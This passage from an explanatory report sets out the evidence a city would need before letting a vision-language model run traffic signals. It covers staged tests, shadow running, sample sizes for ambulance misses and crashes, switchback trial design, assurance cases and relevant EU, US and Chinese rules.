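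No VLM, including VLMLight and VLALight, has comparable evidence. Cameras at real junctions have supplied data to a conventional controller, and a language model has chosen signal phases from written data, but no published trial has shown a single model both interpreting camera images and choosing phases on the road.

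## What evidence a deployment would need

A city that wanted a vision-language model to run its signals would therefore have to produce much of the evidence itself. It would be sensible to run a series of tests, starting where mistakes can't hurt anyone. Separate tests also make a failure easier to trace. Al Rafi and colleagues point out that when researchers build a system for one site and test it only as a whole, it is hard to tell which parts helped.

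| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded video | How accurately the model reads real pictures | What its decisions would do to traffic |
| Calibrated simulation with delay and faults | How misreadings, slow answers and broken sensors affect queues | Problems that nobody thought to simulate |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Whether a real signal controller carries out the model's commands | How real drivers respond |
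| Shadow running | Errors and breakdowns under live conditions | The queues that the model's own decisions would have created |
| Supervised switchback trial | The effect on delay and near-collisions | The effect on crashes |
| Wider use with monitoring | Crashes, rare errors and slow decline | Anything before the public is exposed to it |

Engineers can use the results of one test in the next. Suppose recorded video shows that the model misses four of every nine vehicles on one road when the sun is low. Engineers can then remove the same share of that road's vehicles from the simulator's counts for the hour of low sun each morning and measure how long the queue gets, without having to render glare. They can also add the model's measured response times and a failed detector to the same run, since all three problems may occur on the same morning on a real street.

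### Connecting the model to a real signal controller

In most simulations, the software changes the lights directly. On the street, it must send a request to a signal controller, which may delay or reject it. Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects a real controller to simulated traffic. The State of Oregon's *HILS Instruction Manual* recommends this testing partly because standard simulators may lack a controller's more advanced functions.

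*Enabling Real-Time Phase Control in Traffic Signal Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Zhang, Zachár and colleagues, 2026) describes a test rig for software that picks phases as it runs, as a VLM controller would. The rig uses an Econolite controller in a laboratory cabinet, with no lamps attached, and a SUMO model of one four-arm junction. The paper calls the rig the first of its kind, although MnDOT's *Toward implementation of max-pressure control on Minnesota roads* (2024) had described one in which MaxPressure ran the display of a real controller.

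A program between the control software and the signal controller handles one request at a time. It checks the requested phases against a table of conflicts, sends the command and then reads the state of the lights ten times a second until they match the command. Meanwhile, it drops any new command. If the lights haven't changed after 10 seconds, or the controller stops responding, the program stops sending commands until a person or another program restarts it.

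In the tests, the program took less than a millisecond on average to pass a decision to the controller. Zhang, Zachár and colleagues warn that this figure leaves out the controller's reply and the time the lights take to change. A complete light change took about 5.2 seconds, nearly all of it yellow and red clearance. With a VLM that needs 4 to 11 seconds to decide, the connection to the controller would add almost nothing to the delay.

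The rules for dropped and late commands matter more. If a model detects an ambulance two seconds after another phase change has started, the program drops the model's request for the ambulance, and the model has to send it again. The 10-second limit would also cause trouble at a junction with pedestrians. Someone who has just received a walk signal may need 24 seconds to cross, so the program would treat a controller that correctly makes the cars wait as faulty.

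A shutdown of the control software would be worse on a street than in the laboratory. The controller in the rig has no timing plan of its own and receives requests for green only from that software, so if the software stopped, the lights would probably stay on the same phase. A city would also have to connect the ordinary detectors so that actuated control could take over.

The published conflict table also contains a mistake. According to the text, a 1 marks two phases that conflict, but the table has a 1 for all four pairs of phases used in the experiment, which are compatible. A program that followed the printed table would have rejected all four. The lights did change in the experiment, so the error is probably only in the paper. It is still a good reason to test every pair on the real equipment rather than trust a table that looks right.

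This rig had no camera and no VLM. To test a complete system, engineers could feed the model rendered images from the same simulation. They should also test how the system behaves when its connections are cut, including those between junctions. Chen and colleagues list unreliable communication as one of four obstacles to learned signal control. A design like VLALight, which uses information from neighbouring junctions, has to keep working when that information stops.

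### Why shadow running can't show the effect on traffic

In shadow running, the city logs the model's choices while the existing controller still runs the lights. The log shows how often the model responds too late, selects a forbidden phase or reports an ambulance that isn't there, in real weather and with the city's own cameras. It also shows how often the model and the controller choose different phases. If they choose the same phase 99% of the time, the model can hardly improve traffic much, and the city can end the evaluation.

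The log can't show what would have happened if the model had controlled the signals. Suppose 9 vehicles are waiting on one road and 6 on another. The existing controller gives green to the first road, but the model would have chosen the second. Over the next 30 seconds, 5 more vehicles join each queue, and up to 12 can leave on green. The queues become 2 and 11, whereas under the model they would have been 14 and 0.

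The model's next picture shows 2 and 11, which its own decision would not have produced. If it now chooses the second road, the choice looks sensible, but it is partly a response to what the other controller did. Every later picture is also affected by the other controller's decisions.

This hides errors that build up over time. If glare makes the model neglect one road, the existing controller keeps clearing that road, so no long queue forms. The log contains only a series of small disagreements, although the model might have left drivers waiting for ten minutes if it had been in control. Engineers can simulate what would have followed each disagreement, but then they are relying on the simulator again.

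If the model doesn't control the signals, drivers can't change their routes in response to its decisions, and pedestrians can't lose patience with its red lights. Only a trial in which the model runs the signals can measure those effects.

### How many ambulances are enough

Shadow running is a good way to collect rare cases, because a mistake in the log delays nobody. The number needed follows from a short calculation. If a model misses a share p of ambulances, the chance that it recognises n of them in a row is

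(1 − p)ⁿ

The limit of about 3/n used earlier for a perfect record comes from setting this to 5%.

VLMLight's traffic records contain 46 emergency vehicles (22 at Songdo, 17 at Yau Ma Tei and 7 at Massy), which puts that limit at about 6.5%. But Wang and colleagues tested only on the last ten minutes of each half-hour record. If the emergency vehicles were spread evenly, the test included about 15 of them, which raises the limit to roughly 20%.

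To bring the upper limit on its miss rate down to 0.1%, the model would have to recognise about 3,000 ambulances without missing any. A single miss would raise the limit to 0.16%. At a junction that ten ambulances pass each day, the model would miss one every day or two at a miss rate of 6.5%, and one about every 100 days at 0.1%.

Collecting 3,000 passages would take 300 days at that junction, or 15 days at 20 such junctions. The shorter collection would cover fewer conditions. Two weeks in June, for example, would include no snow and little darkness. If only 600 of the 3,000 passages were at night, a perfect record would put an upper bound of 0.5% on the night-time miss rate. Repeated passages of the same few ambulances past the same camera would also provide less evidence than the same number of varied passages. The city would need the ambulance service's location data to find the misses.

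Whether a city needs the 0.1% limit depends on its other equipment. If ambulances already trigger preemption themselves, it matters little if the VLM misses one. If the city plans to use the VLM instead of that equipment, 3,000 passages is a reasonable minimum.

### Why crashes take too long to count

A city would most like to know whether the new controller causes more crashes, but crashes are too rare for a short trial. Suppose a busy junction has an average of 5 a year and a better controller would reduce that to 4. If crashes occur independently, the yearly counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. The number of junction-years needed with each controller is

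n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (5 + 4) / (5 − 4)² ≈ 71

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, counting differences in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. A city could meet the requirement by running the new controller at 71 junctions and the old one at 71 others for a year.

Real counts usually vary more than this, because some junctions are more dangerous than others and some winters are worse. If the variance is twice the average, the requirement doubles to about 142 junction-years with each controller. The requirement also grows as crashes get rarer. Detecting a fall from 1 crash a year to 0.8 takes about 353 junction-years with each controller. If fatal crashes happen once every ten years at a junction, detecting a 20% fall in them would take about 3,500.

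A trial that finds no difference in crashes could also miss a real increase. If each group had 355 crashes in 71 junction-years, the new controller could still be causing about 16% more crashes.

### Near-collisions as a substitute

Researchers therefore count events that are more common than crashes and resemble them. These counts are called surrogate safety measures. Time to collision, described earlier, suits one car following another. For paths that cross, a common choice is

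post-encroachment time = when the second road user arrives − when the first one leaves

with both times measured at the spot where the paths cross. If a turning car clears the crossing and a cyclist reaches the same spot 0.8 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. Researchers might count every value below 1.5 seconds as a conflict. Other measures include hard braking and the number of vehicles that enter on red.

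The gain in speed is enormous. If a junction has 20 conflicts a day under the old controller and 16 under the new one, the formula used for crashes gives

7.85 × (20 + 16) / (20 − 16)² ≈ 18 days

with each controller at that single junction. In practice it would take longer, because rain and busy days make conflicts cluster.

The weakness is in the step from conflicts to crashes:

crashes = conflicts × chance that a conflict ends in a crash

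The trial should record the speeds involved in conflicts as well as their number, because crashes can rise even when conflicts fall. With 20 conflicts a day and 5 crashes a year, one conflict in 1,460 ends in a crash. Suppose the new controller cuts conflicts to 16 a day but leaves the roads emptier, so that cars travel faster. If one conflict in 1,100 then ends in a crash, crashes rise slightly, to 5.3 a year.

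A conflict count can also fall without the crossing becoming safer. If pedestrians stop using a crossing because the wait is too long, fewer people are exposed to near misses. Researchers should report the number of people crossing and the number of conflicts per thousand of them.

The measurements also need sensors separate from the controller's. If glare hides a cyclist from the controller's camera, a count of near-collisions from the same camera will leave out that cyclist. Separate radar, or a second camera with vehicle-tracking software that people have checked, would avoid this. Low counts of near-collisions are a good reason to continue a trial, but they don't replace a crash record.

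### Designing a switchback trial

A switchback trial alternates the VLM and the existing controller at the same junctions in random order. This avoids the main faults of a before-and-after comparison, because both controllers operate through the same seasons, roadworks and school holidays. Most research on such trials comes from online businesses and computer networks, which also have queues and customers who affect one another.

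The main difficulty is carry-over, in which one controller inherits the traffic left by the other. If the VLM leaves 30 extra vehicles waiting when its period ends, the existing controller has to clear them, and its own figures suffer. The time this takes is

extra vehicles / (capacity − arrivals)

With a capacity of 1,000 vehicles an hour and 900 arriving, 30 vehicles take 18 minutes to clear. With 950 arriving, they take 36.

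In the model in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022), carry-over between periods prevents the error of a standard switchback from shrinking faster than one divided by the cube root of the trial's length. Halving the error therefore takes a trial at least eight times as long, whereas four times would normally be enough without carry-over. Discarding the first part of each period, called a burn-in, helped considerably in the paper's numerical experiments.

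*Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021), which concerns data traffic, recommends periods long enough for carry-over to fade. At a junction, the simplest way to do this is to switch controllers at about 3 a.m. and run each one for a whole day. Queues are close to zero at that hour, and each controller handles complete rush hours. However, a month then contains only about 30 periods. Two-hour periods would provide many more, but researchers would have to discard a quarter of the data as a half-hour burn-in, and a switch in the middle of the morning peak would be hard to interpret.

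The VLM and the existing controller should be assigned at random within pairs of similar days. For example, a coin toss could decide whether the VLM runs on the first Monday or the second, with the existing controller running on the other. This prevents one controller from getting most of the Fridays.

The length of the trial depends on how much delay varies between days. If the standard deviation is 8 seconds and the researchers want to detect a difference of 4, each controller needs

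7.85 × 2 × 8² / 4² ≈ 63 days

or about 18 weeks for both. If pairing similar days reduces the standard deviation to 5 seconds, 25 days each would be enough. Researchers can estimate the variation from the existing controller's records before they start. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) also proposes a way to estimate from data how long carry-over lasts.

Neighbouring junctions complicate the comparison, because a VLM running one junction can lengthen the queue at the next without that delay being counted in its results. That study describes how companies handle the same problem by treating a whole city as one unit. A traffic department could do this with a group of connected junctions that all change controller on the same day. It should also measure the ring of junctions just outside the group, which would keep their existing control. Using several groups far apart,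 each switching between controllers in its own random order, would show whether the result depends on the location.

### What to measure, and when to stop

Average delay can fall even when some drivers wait much longer. If 1,000 drivers on a main road each save 5 seconds and 50 on a side road each lose a minute, the average falls by 1.9 seconds. The trial should report each approach separately, including its longest red light and the wait that only one driver in twenty exceeds. The city should decide in advance how much worse the worst-served approach may get.

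Pedestrians need their own measures, such as how long they wait, how many are still in the road when their clearance time ends, and how many cross on red. Longer waits may first lead to more people crossing on red. For buses, delay per person is fairer than delay per vehicle. Delaying a bus with 40 passengers by 20 seconds adds 800 person-seconds of delay, which cancels out a saving of 5 seconds each for 160 people in cars. Lateness at the next stop matters too, because a late bus picks up more passengers and falls further behind.

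The researchers should include every hour of the days assigned to the VLM in its results, even the hours when the fallback controller had taken over. If they leave out those hours, and the fallback mostly takes over in heavy rain, the VLM's average will exclude rainy hours that the existing controller's average includes. They can report separately how often the fallback was needed.

Rules for stopping the trial early should differ for harm and for success. The city should suspend the trial at once if the new system trips the conflict monitor, if a pedestrian clearance is cut short or if the signals may have contributed to a crash. It could also return a junction to its existing control for the day if traffic on any approach twice waits longer than an agreed limit. Control room staff should be able to take either step without asking the supplier.

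A trial should not end early just because the results look good. If researchers check the results ten times and stop as soon as the difference is significant at the usual 5% level, a useless controller will appear to work about 19% of the time. They should fix the end date in advance or use a stricter test for each early check.

### Wider use as a continuing test

A successful trial at a dozen junctions would still provide almost no evidence about crashes. A city can keep gathering evidence as it expands the system, provided it doesn't switch every junction at once. If it plans to convert 150, it could convert 75 chosen at random in the first year and the others in the second. The first year would then provide 75 junction-years with each controller, just over the 71 needed to detect a fall from 5 crashes per junction per year to 4, if the counts follow a Poisson distribution.

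This is a small burden for the city, since it probably can't install everything in one year anyway. Starting with the worst junctions, as most cities would be tempted to do, would make the controller look better than it is because of regression to the mean. The city would also need to keep a few junctions on the old control after the second year so that it still has a current comparison.

### An assurance case, and what reopens it

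All this evidence has to support a decision about a particular system at particular junctions, and an assurance case is the written argument for that decision. It divides a main claim, such as "the signals at this junction are at least as safe under the new controller as under the old one", into smaller claims. It lists the evidence and assumptions for each, so that readers can see which parts are weak.

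The evidence that the controller never cuts short the time pedestrians have to finish crossing might be that this clearance time is fixed in the signal controller and that 10,000 attempts to shorten it in hardware-in-the-loop tests all failed. This claim doesn't depend on the VLM. The evidence that ambulances wait no longer than before might be 3,000 passages in shadow running. That evidence would apply only while the cameras, the model, its instructions and the markings on local ambulances stay the same.

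Small changes to a system can make earlier tests invalid. VLMLight lost its advantage for emergency vehicles at Songdo when Wang and colleagues gave it a smaller vision model, so a city that had tested only the first model would have had no valid evidence about the second. The same problem can arise if someone moves a camera to a lower pole or changes the prompt, for instance by deleting the instruction to report only clearly visible special vehicles.

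Not every change requires a complete repeat.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Evidence that still stands |
|---|---|---|
| New model or new version | Recorded video, simulation, shadow running, then a short trial | Fixed yellow and clearance times |
| New prompt | Recorded video and shadow running, then a trial if decisions change much | Fixed times, hardware tests if the output format is the same |
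| Moved or replaced camera | New video from that camera, then shadow running there | Results from other junctions |
| New signal controller or phase plan | Hardware-in-the-loop and simulation | Tests of how the model reads pictures |

If a model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier may update or withdraw it. The contract should fix the version and require notice of any change. Otherwise the city may learn of a new version only when drivers complain.

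### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and suitable accuracy. The high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, but it is not entirely clear whether a VLM controller is such a component.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples based on draft guidelines, lists an AI system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly. It also lists a controller that gives some road users priority, and the reasons given include gridlock and blocked ambulances, which a conflict monitor would not catch. The page excludes systems that analyse traffic flow without directly triggering changes.

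The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, supports the opposite reading. Under its recitals, a system has a safety function only if the supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The recitals exclude systems meant solely for "performance optimisation" or "service efficiency". A supplier that sells a VLM controller only as a way to cut delay could try to use this exclusion. That would be harder for the supplier of a system like VLMLight, whose main selling point is getting ambulances through. The consultation on the draft guidelines closed before the amendment was adopted, so the Commission may still revise its examples.

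McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, adds that the rule applies only if the body using the system has been designated a "critical entity". The same controller could therefore count as high-risk in one city but not in another, even if the junctions are equally dangerous.

The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) postpones the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), from the European transport-technology partnership ERTICO, lists traffic management infrastructure as an example of these systems. McCann FitzGerald explains that a system already in use by the new start date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If replacing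 a vision model counts as a significant change, a city that did so in 2028 might have to comply two years before that deadline.

US states must adopt the national manual on traffic control devices or a version that substantially conforms to it. The manual governs what road users see, such as the meaning of each light and the yellow between phases. A VLM controller that shows ordinary signals in the usual order would probably not need federal permission to experiment, and the federal transport department's AI policy doesn't cover city signals. The decision would rest mainly with the state or city and its engineers.

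China's national standards for installing signals (GB 14886) and for signal controllers (GB 25280) deal mainly with the lights and the equipment, so they constrain a VLM much as the American rules do. None of these laws or standards sets a maximum share of ambulances that a model may miss or a minimum length for a trial, so a city could follow all of them and still know very little about how well its model works.

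### More authority needs more evidence

A model that only informs people needs the least evidence. *Autonomous Traffic Signal Optimization Using Digital Twin and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a design in which other software tests possible signal timings in a live computer model of the roads, and a language model explains the chosen one to the operator. The design keeps the language model out of the control loop because its output can vary. The main risk is that an operator accepts a poor choice because the explanation is fluent.

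| What the model does | Evidence to have first |
|---|---|
| Describes scenes or explains decisions to staff | Misses and false alarms on the city's own video, and a check that staff still look at the cameras |
| Proposes timings to an engineer | The same, plus a simulation of each proposal |
| Adjusts a conventional controller or decides which controller acts | The same, plus hardware-in-the-loop, shadow running and a switchback trial |
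| Chooses the phase | All of these with stricter limits on rare errors, an assurance case and a gradual expansion that keeps some junctions for comparison |

A city can also reduce the evidence it needs by limiting what the model can do. If the model may only lengthen a green light by up to 15 seconds, engineers can simulate a controller that makes the worst permitted choice every time. They might find that these choices add 10 seconds to the average delay and never leave anyone waiting longer than three minutes. The city could then accept a short trial, because even a model that was always wrong would do limited harm.

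The same method works for direct control, but the worst case is much more severe. A model that chooses every phase could give the emptiest road a green whenever the rules allowed it. With a three-minute limit on waiting, the busiest road might get one 25-second green every three minutes, enough for about 12 vehicles per lane. If 30 vehicles per lane arrive in that time, each lane's queue grows by 18 vehicles every three minutes. At 7 metres per vehicle, the queue would fill a 400-metre road in under ten minutes. The city would then have to rely on evidence that the model rarely behaves like this, or on a fallback controller that takes over before the road is full.
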